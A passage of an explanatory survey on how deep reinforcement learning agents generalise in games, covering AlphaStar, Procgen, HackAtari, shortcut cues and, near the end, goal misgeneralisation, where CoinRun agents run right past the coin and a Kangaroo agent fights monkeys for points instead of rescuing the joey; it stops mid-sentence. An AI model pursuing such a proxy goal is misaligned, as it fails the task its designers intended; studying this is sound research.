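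The human data therefore stayed in use throughout training. The agent started from the imitation network, lost reward when its action probabilities moved away from that network's, and in some games earned extra reward for following a human build order. The table shows the effect of each addition in a smaller experiment, which used one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Strength is measured in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means about ten wins for every loss.

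| How the agent used human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was weaker than the game's Very Easy opponent, which scored 418. Training with reward after imitation scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. The penalty works a little like DAgger, because it compares the agent with a model of human play in situations that the agent has reached. But that model learned only from situations that people reached, so it is least reliable in situations unlike those in the replays, where correcting the agent would be most useful.

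The choice of opponents was just as important. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that practises only against its latest self can therefore keep forgetting how to beat one strategy while learning to beat the next. AlphaStar instead trained in a league that kept copies of earlier agents. The main agents played more often against past opponents that beat them more often. They played an opponent with a 60% win rate against them three times as often as one with 20%. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in either the current main agents or the league as a whole. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 distinct players.

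An agent can have a good average score and still have a weakness that a specialist opponent would find. In the smaller experiment, agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo, close to the 1,540 of agents that also practised against past versions. But their worst win rate against any of their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the others. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

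Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents on unfamiliar opponents in two ways. First, they trained some agents to each follow a particular human strategy and kept them out of the training league. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on, but the opponents' strategies came from human play, which the league also drew on. Second, AlphaStar played people on Battle.net under an anonymous account, and the service chose the maps and opponents. The final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 as each of the other two races. Their ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, which placed them above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, Battle.net's top league.

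This is strong evidence that AlphaStar could handle opponents it had never met, but much weaker evidence that it could handle opponents who had studied it. The anonymous account prevented people from preparing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent over repeated games. The Doom competition organiser could beat every agent after learning their habits.

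Luo and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's observations, rewards and training were specific to StarCraft II, so its rank doesn't show whether the trained network could play another game. Even within StarCraft II, DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each race.

### Getting more out of fixed replays

Few researchers can run a training league for 44 days. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) asked how much an agent can learn from StarCraft II replays without playing during training. They trained agents for all three races on ten maps, using about 1.4 million games by the top 22% of players, which amount to more than 30 years of play.

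The main difficulty is coverage, the extent to which the data include the relevant combinations of situation and action. With $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, nearly all combinations are missing. Several methods that did well on smaller benchmarks sometimes failed to win a single game against the weakest test opponent, and none of them beat plain imitation. Methods that estimate the value of actions people never took are especially vulnerable, because they train without playing games that could correct a wrong estimate.

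The successful methods began by learning what people do and how likely they are to win from each situation, then used the estimated chances of winning to improve on the imitated play. The best agents won 90% of their games against the imitation agent that DeepMind had published with AlphaStar. Mathieu and colleagues also gave the network each player's rating in training and set it to the maximum in play, so that it would imitate strong players rather than average ones. Agents can therefore learn from fixed replays to play better than is typical in them, but the improvements depend on choices that appear somewhere in the data.

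More recent work uses language models with smaller sets of examples. Ahn and colleagues (2025) combined several imitation models with a planner and trained on only 30,800 to 39,900 examples per race. They tested the system on every pairing of the three races, whereas the earlier language-model systems they compare it with each covered a single pairing. *Play Like Champions* (2026) instead uses StarCraft II replays to advise human players on how to improve. A person still plays the game, so the system never has to handle situations created by a long series of its own moves.

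### Counter-Strike from pixels and recordings

Pearce and Zhu's agent plays *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooter from 2012. Like the Doom agents, it works from pixels, in this case colour images of 280 × 150 pixels, without sound, radar or health display. Like the StarCraft network, it learned from human play, which Pearce and Zhu had it imitate because the game runs too slowly for large-scale trial and error.

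The researchers joined public servers as spectators and recorded 95 hours of play, or 5.5 million frames, usually following the best player on the server. The servers didn't provide data on which buttons people pressed, so a program inferred this from other data, such as the drop in ammunition when a player fired. The network trained first on these recordings, then on 3.3 hours of accurately logged play by one strong player.

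Imitating several people at once caused a problem that the StarCraft work didn't have. In early trials, the network predicted mouse movement as a continuous quantity. When people sometimes went left and sometimes right, the agent steered midway between the two paths, because that minimised the average squared error. Pearce and Zhu solved this by making the network choose among 19 horizontal and 13 vertical movements.

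The agent made 3.72 kills a minute at medium difficulty on the map where it had trained. The built-in opponents made 2.41, a casual player 3.51 and a strong player 7.80. Each human figure comes from one person playing for ten minutes, so the comparison with humans is rough.

The agent's failures fit the theory of compounding errors. It navigated badly in a part of the map that people rarely visit, and it got into a position it couldn't recover from about once every ten minutes, or once every 9,600 decisions at 16 decisions a second. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been recoverable. The game mode probably helped too, because a player who dies starts again somewhere else on the map.

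Pearce and Zhu then tested the agent on three maps that were not in its training data, with different layouts, scenery and character models. They measured its kills per minute first without further training and then after fine-tuning on ten minutes of expert play on the new map.

| Unseen map | Without further training | After fine-tuning on ten minutes of play |
|---|---|---|
| Inferno | 0.44 | 0.84 |
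| Mirage | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Nuke | 0.19 | 1.04 |

Without further training, the agent scored 88% to 95% lower on the new maps than on the familiar one. Some of that drop may be because the new maps are harder, since no agent was fully trained on them for comparison. Training on the ten minutes of new recordings still helped a lot. For comparison, an agent without the 95 hours of earlier training needed one to two hours of expert play on the original map to reach 0.5 to 1 kills a minute. Much of what the network had learned was therefore useful on the new maps, even though it could hardly play there at first.

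## How much performance is lost on unseen levels, and how far does varied training restore it?

The low scores on the new Counter-Strike maps and in the second Doom maze may partly reflect harder maps rather than unfamiliar ones. Procedural generation, in which a program creates the levels, largely solves this problem. Researchers can generate thousands of levels and split them randomly into training and test sets, so that the test levels are no harder on average. They can also vary the number of training levels and keep everything else the same.

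### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game they wrote for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward.

The agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, except for one that had an unlimited supply. Each trained for 256 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them. An agent with only 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times in the same number of rounds.

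The experiment compared DQN's three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one from IMPALA, a system for training a single network on many games. Each score below is an average over five training runs, and the agents were not trained further on the unseen levels. The maximum score is 100 and only the coin earns a reward, so the scores should roughly equal the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
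|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

The deeper network, trained on 500 levels, scores 99.16 on those levels and 80.25 on unseen ones, a generalisation gap of 18.91 points. The gap shrinks to 1.83 points with 4,000 training levels and to 0.27 with 16,000.

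With 100 training levels, DQN's network and the deeper network do equally badly on unseen levels. The deeper network is about 10 points ahead with 500 levels and 17 points ahead with 4,000, so its design helps only when the training set is varied enough. With 16,000 levels, DQN's network also has a small gap between its scores on training and unseen levels, but this is partly because its training score has dropped by 10 points.

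The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a second game, where agents find their way through random mazes, the gap between training and unseen levels was still 15 points with 8,000 training levels, and it took about 64,000 to reduce it to one point. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, an agent trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.71 on those levels and 11.38 on unseen ones. But an agent trained on unlimited levels scored 15.89 on unseen levels, so more variety can keep improving an agent after the gap has almost disappeared.

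### Sixteen games and a fixed order

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, mazes, shooters and a game in which a fish eats smaller fish. In every game, the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses among the same 15 actions. A program varies the layout, the position and timing of objects, and the images used for objects and backgrounds.

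Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and closing this gap took up to 10,000 training levels. Larger networks again did better on unseen levels, while DQN's network almost completely failed to learn.

In many of the games, a larger training set also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual, because a network normally fits a small set of examples more easily than a large one. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach the agent skills it needs for the harder ones. When they trained agents on a single difficult level in each of eight games, the agents scored zero even after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward.

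Another experiment presented the levels in a fixed order. Every attempt began on the same first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next, much as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels. When the order became random, their scores collapsed, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. But the agents rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so the collapse could have come from practising on very few levels, from the fixed order, or from both. Atari agents also train on few levels in a fixed order.

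### Comparing scores with chance

A score on unseen levels means little without knowing how well an agent can do without any skill. To put all 16 games on one scale, Cobbe and colleagues used

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average score, $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible score, and $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent that trained with the image blanked out. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, $R_{\max}$ is 10 and $R_{\min}$ is 5, so an agent that can't see anything still gets the coin about half the time. An agent that averages 7.5 has a normalised score of 0.5. The 2018 version of CoinRun was somewhat different, but the 67 points on unseen levels after training on 100 levels probably include a lot of coins that a blind agent would also have reached.

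*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) recommends reporting the random-play score on the same levels next to every generalization gap. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 others. He also compared the probabilistic and greedy rules for choosing actions, as Justesen and Risi had done with their StarCraft bot. These are the scores on unseen levels in five of the games.

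| Game | Random play | Trained agent, action drawn by probability | Trained agent, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same network scores half as much as random play when it always takes its top-ranked action, but five times as much as random play under the other rule for choosing actions. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top-ranked action may repeat a failing move where random play would eventually get past the obstacle, but he did not test this directly. In Heist, longer training raised the score on the 200 training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not raise the score on unseen levels.

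Most agents in this experiment trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number, so their preferences between actions were often weak. The rule for choosing actions should matter less for agents with strong preferences. Keshari also examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled actions according to their probabilities, but in nine the testing code did not set this explicitly.

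### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

PPO still does significantly worse on unseen levels than on training levels in all 16 Procgen games, according to *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Recent papers usually train agents on 200 levels in the easy setting, as do *Impoola* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

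No common ranking shows which agent scores best. *Impoola* uses the original scale, while *Studying the Interplay* divides each score by PPO's score in the same game. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also tests agents on unseen levels, but its agents learn from recordings made by expert, half-trained and random agents, so their results are not directly comparable with those of agents that practised for 25 million steps.

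The older scores are easier to compare, at least within one paper. In *DNA* (2022), the average normalised score in the hard setting was 0.49 for PPO, 0.65 for DNA, the paper's new method, and 0.75 for PPG, a refinement of PPO. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports 42.8 for PPO, 64.9 for PPG and 66.0 for DreamerV3 after 50 million steps, on a scale of 100. The gap between DreamerV3 and PPO varied widely between games. DreamerV3 scored 23.81 to PPO's 3.99 in Plunder, but 11.04 to PPO's 21.69 in FruitBot.

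These comparisons give one score per game, so they don't show how much performance an agent loses on unseen levels. PPG's published code, for instance, trains on the full range of levels and has no separate test. A high score in that setting requires an agent to cope with a constant supply of new levels, but it also depends on how quickly the agent learns.

Google DeepMind's more recent *disco rl* tests whether a learning rule generalises to new games. A program developed the rule by training agents on 57 Atari games. DeepMind then applied the rule unchanged to Procgen, and reported results that beat or rivalled the best methods on several benchmarks. DeepMind calls this test zero-shot because the rule was not developed on Procgen, but the agents still had to learn each game.

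### Making levels harder to memorise

When more levels aren't available, researchers can change the training so that the network finds it harder to memorise the ones it has. Methods of this kind are called regularisation. One of the oldest, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

where $\theta_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two cues always appear together in training, such as a monster's outline and its colour. The network could give one cue a weight of 1 and ignore the other, or give each a weight of 0.5, and its output would be the same. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty favours using both. If the colour changes in a new level, the network still has half of its evidence for a monster.

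Dropout sets each unit in the network to zero with a fixed probability during training, so the output can't depend on just a few units. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using averages over the current batch of examples, and these averages vary slightly between batches. Image augmentation alters the image before the network receives it. Cobbe and colleagues painted several rectangles of random size and colour over each CoinRun frame. The rectangles usually don't change the correct action, so the network learns not to rely on any one small part of the image.

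Dropout, L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and data augmentation each improved results on unseen levels for agents trained on 500 levels, with dropout helping less than L2 regularisation. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these methods. Random actions may take the agent off its usual path through a level, so that it has to learn what to do from there. Combining L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and augmentation worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone, which suggests that they mostly fix the same problem.

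Augmentation can also remove information that the agent needs. In Heist, a Procgen game, a key opens only locks of its own colour. In Plunder, the player has to sink ships of one colour, which a picture in the bottom left corner identifies. Converting the image to grey would make some keys or ships indistinguishable. In Plunder, a random rectangle over the corner picture could hide which ships to sink, and recolouring only that picture would point to the wrong ones. Training would then push the network towards the same action for images that call for different actions.

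Texture randomisation in Doom avoids this problem because it changes only the surfaces of the maze. A program that alters the finished image can't treat walls and keys differently unless someone supplies their positions. Cobbe and colleagues expect that the best kind of augmentation will differ from game to game.

### Changed modes of Atari games

Regularisation has less effect when the rules change. Many Atari games have built-in modes that their designers added for variety. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames and tested it on other modes. The regularised agents used both dropout and an L2 penalty. The last column gives the score of an agent trained on the changed mode for 50 million frames.

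| Changed mode | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, regularised | Trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

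In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. An agent trained on the default mode was tested in a mode where some cars change speed. It scored about half as much as an agent trained for that mode, although the cars looked the same. In a mode with more and faster vehicles, it scored only 0.2, while repeating the single best action would have scored 5.0. Its score on this mode rose and then fell as it trained on the default mode, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

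Regularisation raised most of the zero-shot scores but lowered the one in Breakout. The regularised agents still scored well below the scores in the last column, except in Freeway with more vehicles, where even the agent trained on that mode had barely learned to play.

The benefit was clearer when Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for another 50 million frames on each changed mode. A fair comparison is an agent trained for 100 million frames on the changed mode alone, because the total training is the same.

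| Changed mode | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, regularised first | Trained on the changed mode for 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster vehicles | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 5,026.8 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 979.7 |
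| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 574.1 | 583.0 | 567.7 |

The regularised network was a better starting point than the ordinary one in all six modes. In Hero, its average score was eight times as high, though individual runs varied by thousands of points. Starting from it didn't always beat training for 100 million frames on the changed mode, but one network trained on the default mode can be the starting point for many others, which saves training time.

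The gain in Freeway may be large because an untrained agent in that mode hardly ever crosses the road, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. A network that has already learned to move upwards reaches the other side more often, even if it has learned little about avoiding cars.

### Learning from one or two levels

Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, tested agents trained on at most two levels. They used GVGAI (General Video Game AI), a collection of more than 180 simple arcade games with at least five levels each. A competition built on GVGAI provided two levels for training and kept three hidden, and even the best entries did no better than random play on the hidden levels.

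Balla and colleagues trained three versions of A2C, a close relative of A3C, on four games. In Zelda, where the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding enemies, the best agent won 82% and 90% of its games on its two training levels, but no agent won a game on a level it hadn't trained on.

In Seaquest, a submarine has to avoid sea animals and come up for air. Agents trained on levels 0 and 1 with the basic version of A2C won only 15% of games on level 3 and 10% on level 4. Agents trained on levels 0 and 3 instead won every game on all five levels, and the average score on level 4 rose from 411 to 5,333. Level 3 has five times as many divers to rescue and gives 1,000 points for bringing four of them to the surface together, so agents trained on it learn to collect them. Balla and colleagues left one of the three training runs on levels 0 and 3 out of the averages because it failed.

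More varied training did not always help. One Zelda level contained three types of enemy that moved differently, and agents trained on a pair of levels that included it almost never won, even on those two levels. An agent has to make some progress on varied levels before it can learn anything general from them.

### Adjusting the difficulty

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by starting with easy levels. They wrote level generators for four GVGAI games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Harder levels have more enemies or objects and more complicated layouts, and some are larger.

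Training starts at difficulty 0, with a new level for every attempt. A win raises the difficulty by 0.01 and a loss lowers it by 0.01, so the agent needs 100 more wins than losses to reach the hardest levels. The difficulty stops rising if the agent wins only half its games.

Justesen and colleagues compared this with training at the highest difficulty from the start. They tested both kinds of agent on 30 generated levels at that difficulty and on each game's five human-designed levels. The last column below shows the average score on those five levels, and brackets show the highest possible scores.

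| Game | Difficulty in training | Hardest generated levels | Levels designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | always highest | 4.38 (6.87) | 1.39 (8.40) |
| Zelda | adjusted | 4.51 (6.87) | 2.41 (8.40) |
| Frogs | always highest | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Frogs | adjusted | 0.57 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Solarfox | always highest | 32.43 (51.83) | 28.39 (46.00) |
| Solarfox | adjusted | 21.40 (51.83) | 17.30 (46.00) |
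| Boulderdash | always highest | 8.32 (29.80) | 6.97 (50.00) |
| Boulderdash | adjusted | 4.86 (29.80) | 1.77 (50.00) |

Adjusting the difficulty made the biggest difference in Frogs, a version of Frogger in which the player crosses roads and rivers. Agents trained only on the hardest levels never won, while those that began with easy levels won 57% of the time. The method did worse in Boulderdash and Solarfox, where the difficulty never reached its maximum during training. In Boulderdash it rose no higher than 0.2, so the agents never practised on hard levels.

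*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that also trains the level generator. One agent builds a platform course or racetrack piece by piece while another tries to get through it. The builder's reward depends partly on the player's progress, so it learns to make courses that are difficult but possible. A separate input sets the difficulty. Gisslén and colleagues report that players trained this way complete significantly more courses. The agents receive positions and measured distances rather than screen images, so the result is weak evidence about learning from pixels.

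### Levels designed by people

The last column of the table shows how much performance on human-designed levels depends on the level generator. The Frogs agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels won no games on the human-designed ones. But in Solarfox, the agent trained at the highest difficulty reached 63% of the possible score on generated levels and 62% on human-designed ones, though this comes from only one training run.

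Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels for each game and compared them with the human-designed levels to find out what the generators left out. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the row where the player starts, which the generator never produces. In Boulderdash, the human-designed levels have a fixed amount of open space, while the generated ones look more like caves. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels are similar to the generated ones.

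This comparison doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. The other four Frogs levels resembled some of the generated ones, and the agents still lost on them. In Zelda, agents scored a much smaller share of the possible points on the human-designed levels than on the generated ones, although the human-designed levels did not stand out in the comparison. The comparison reduces each level to two numbers, so it may miss details that matter to a player.

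The kind of training level can matter more than the number. An agent trained on four human-designed Zelda levels averaged 1.91 points on the fifth. Agents trained on generated levels scored at most 0.96 there, although they had a new level for every attempt.

CoinRun and Procgen have no such outside test. Their training and test levels come from the same generator, so an agent can depend on a regularity in those levels and still have a gap of zero. For example, every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that has only learned to run right can do as well on unseen levels as one that looks for the coin. The difference would appear only if someone moved the coin.

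## Why do trained agents fail at changes that people find trivial?

When an agent scores badly on a new level, the level may just be hard. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the Atari console's memory during a game, so that cars stop, enemies disappear or objects change colour. They took agents trained only on the ordinary games and tested them on the changed ones without further training.

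### Easier games, lower scores

The study tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, three later versions of it (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained for 200 million frames per game, about as much as DQN had in 2015. The tests covered 32 changes to 17 games.

For comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128, leaving out those who didn't finish, stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. The table gives average scores before and after the change for two of the algorithms and for people.

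| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player's character coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
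| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games in the human study. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the least affected of the six algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues measure performance in points above random play, which scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO fell from 38.6 points above random play in the ordinary game to 5.6 in the changed one, a loss of 85%. People rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. The human gain looks large partly because people started so low, but they also outscored PPO in the changed game.

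Making a game easier is a better test of what an agent has learned than making it harder. An agent that has learned to return the ball should do at least as well against an opponent that stands still half the time, so a lower score points to a fault in what it learned. If the cars in Freeway become faster and more numerous, a lower score is weaker evidence of a fault, because even an agent that has learned to avoid cars may lose points.

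The comparison with people is less reliable. Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The sample instruction page for Freeway also includes a hint the agents didn't get, that all the cars have stopped. And Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes for the human study because most agents did badly on them and people were expected to cope, so the results can't show the average difference between agents and people. But practice and hints can't explain why PPO fell from 99 to −1 in Boxing when its character turned red.

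An earlier study with the same software, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), also trained PPO agents on the changed games, for 10 million frames each. In Pong, an agent trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 in that game but −12.6 in the changed one, while an agent trained on the changed game scored 18.1 in it. The changed game was therefore still learnable, and the first agent's score dropped because the change was unfamiliar. For seven of the nine changes tested, the agent trained on the changed game scored about as well as, or better than, the ordinary agent did in the ordinary game.

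Kangaroo is one of the two exceptions. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen, and she also earns points for collecting fruit and punching monkeys. The agent learned to fight instead of rescuing the joey because the game's score rewards fighting. Its score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys were removed. This is the most striking drop in the table, but it partly reflects the loss of the agent's main source of points. Agents trained without monkeys also scored zero, and apparently never found another way to earn points.

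### Two cues that always occur together

The built-in opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, and an agent can return the ball by following either one. The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about. Once the opponent stands still, the height of its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is.

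Researchers often use importance maps to see which parts of an image most affect a network's output, but these maps did not expose the problem. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the maps for Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent was playing sensibly, even though changing the game showed that it wasn't.

An invented example shows why reward can't separate two such cues. Let $s$ be the distance the agent's paddle should move. The agent receives two numbers, $x_1$ from the ball and $x_2$ from the opponent's paddle, and moves by $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In training, both numbers always equal $s$, so the agent plays perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. It earns the same reward whether its weights $(w_1, w_2)$ are $(1, 0)$, which use only the ball, $(0, 1)$, which use only the opponent's paddle, or $(0.5, 0.5)$, which use both equally.

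If both weights start at zero, training changes them by equal amounts and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The agent then moves only half as far as it should when the opponent stands still ($x_2 = 0$), and doesn't move at all when the second cue is reversed ($x_2 = -s$), because the two halves cancel. Ordinary games, however many there are, require only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Including some games with the reversed cue in training would also require that $w_1 - w_2 = 1$, and only (1, 0) satisfies both conditions.

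Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in larger systems. They use the term "observational overfitting" for an agent that comes to depend on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. They describe the observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the game's state, $f$ produces the parts that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ produces the parts specific to level $\theta$, such as the background. The function $h$ combines them into one image. For a simple linear control task, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary training can't remove the dependence on $g_\theta$, much as in the example above. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

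Song and colleagues' clearest case comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a platform game in which the agent earned reward for moving right. It trained on 47 levels and was tested on 11 unseen ones. Importance maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game runs the same way every time, so the timer indicates how far a practised agent has got and therefore which button it should press next. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the same training reward of 5,000.

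Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised scores on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for DQN's network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA's. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real, but it is only about 10%. The scoreboard was one of several shortcuts. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances and so also correlate with progress.

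It is also impossible to tell from the training score which agents depend on such cues. Song and colleagues trained 16 kinds of network on 100 CoinRun levels. All 16 scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but between 2.5 and 6.5 on unseen ones.

In another test, the network received only the level-specific part of the observation, so it could succeed only by memorising each level. DQN's network memorised 30 levels, IMPALA's memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA's couldn't memorise even 2. Larger networks may have done better on unseen CoinRun levels partly because their design makes this kind of memorising harder, even though they have more weights.

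Shortcuts explain the drop in Pong well, and may explain why some Doom bots fired at certain wall textures. They also explain why varied training helps, since it removes the coincidences that shortcuts rely on.

### The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agent plays badly once its shortcut stops working. An agent can also keep playing skilfully but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate this in experiments.

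In Procgen's version of CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and sits next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that avoids every obstacle can earn those points either by heading for the coin or by going right as far as it can.

| Position of the coin | Policy that heads for the coin | Policy that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, on the path to the right | 10 | 10 |
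| Elsewhere, off that path | 10 | 0 |

Only the first row occurs in training, so even over 100,000 levels the agent gets no more reward for seeking the coin than for going right. Going right is also easier to learn, because the agent doesn't have to recognise anything.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

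This can be hard to see from scores, because an agent that goes right often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. When the trained agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right past it. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a coin that the agent couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

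When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, then tested training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, going right no longer earned full reward in training.

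Variety in training doesn't always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

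Another of their experiments removed location as a clue. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. It's debatable whether this is a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether shape or colour mattered.

In their last example, an agent earned reward for opening chests and used up a key on each one. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so the number of keys it found limited its score. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

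Calling these outcomes "goals" requires some way to distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from a broken one. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One treats it as an attempt to earn some reward $R$ and averages over all the rewards it might be pursuing:

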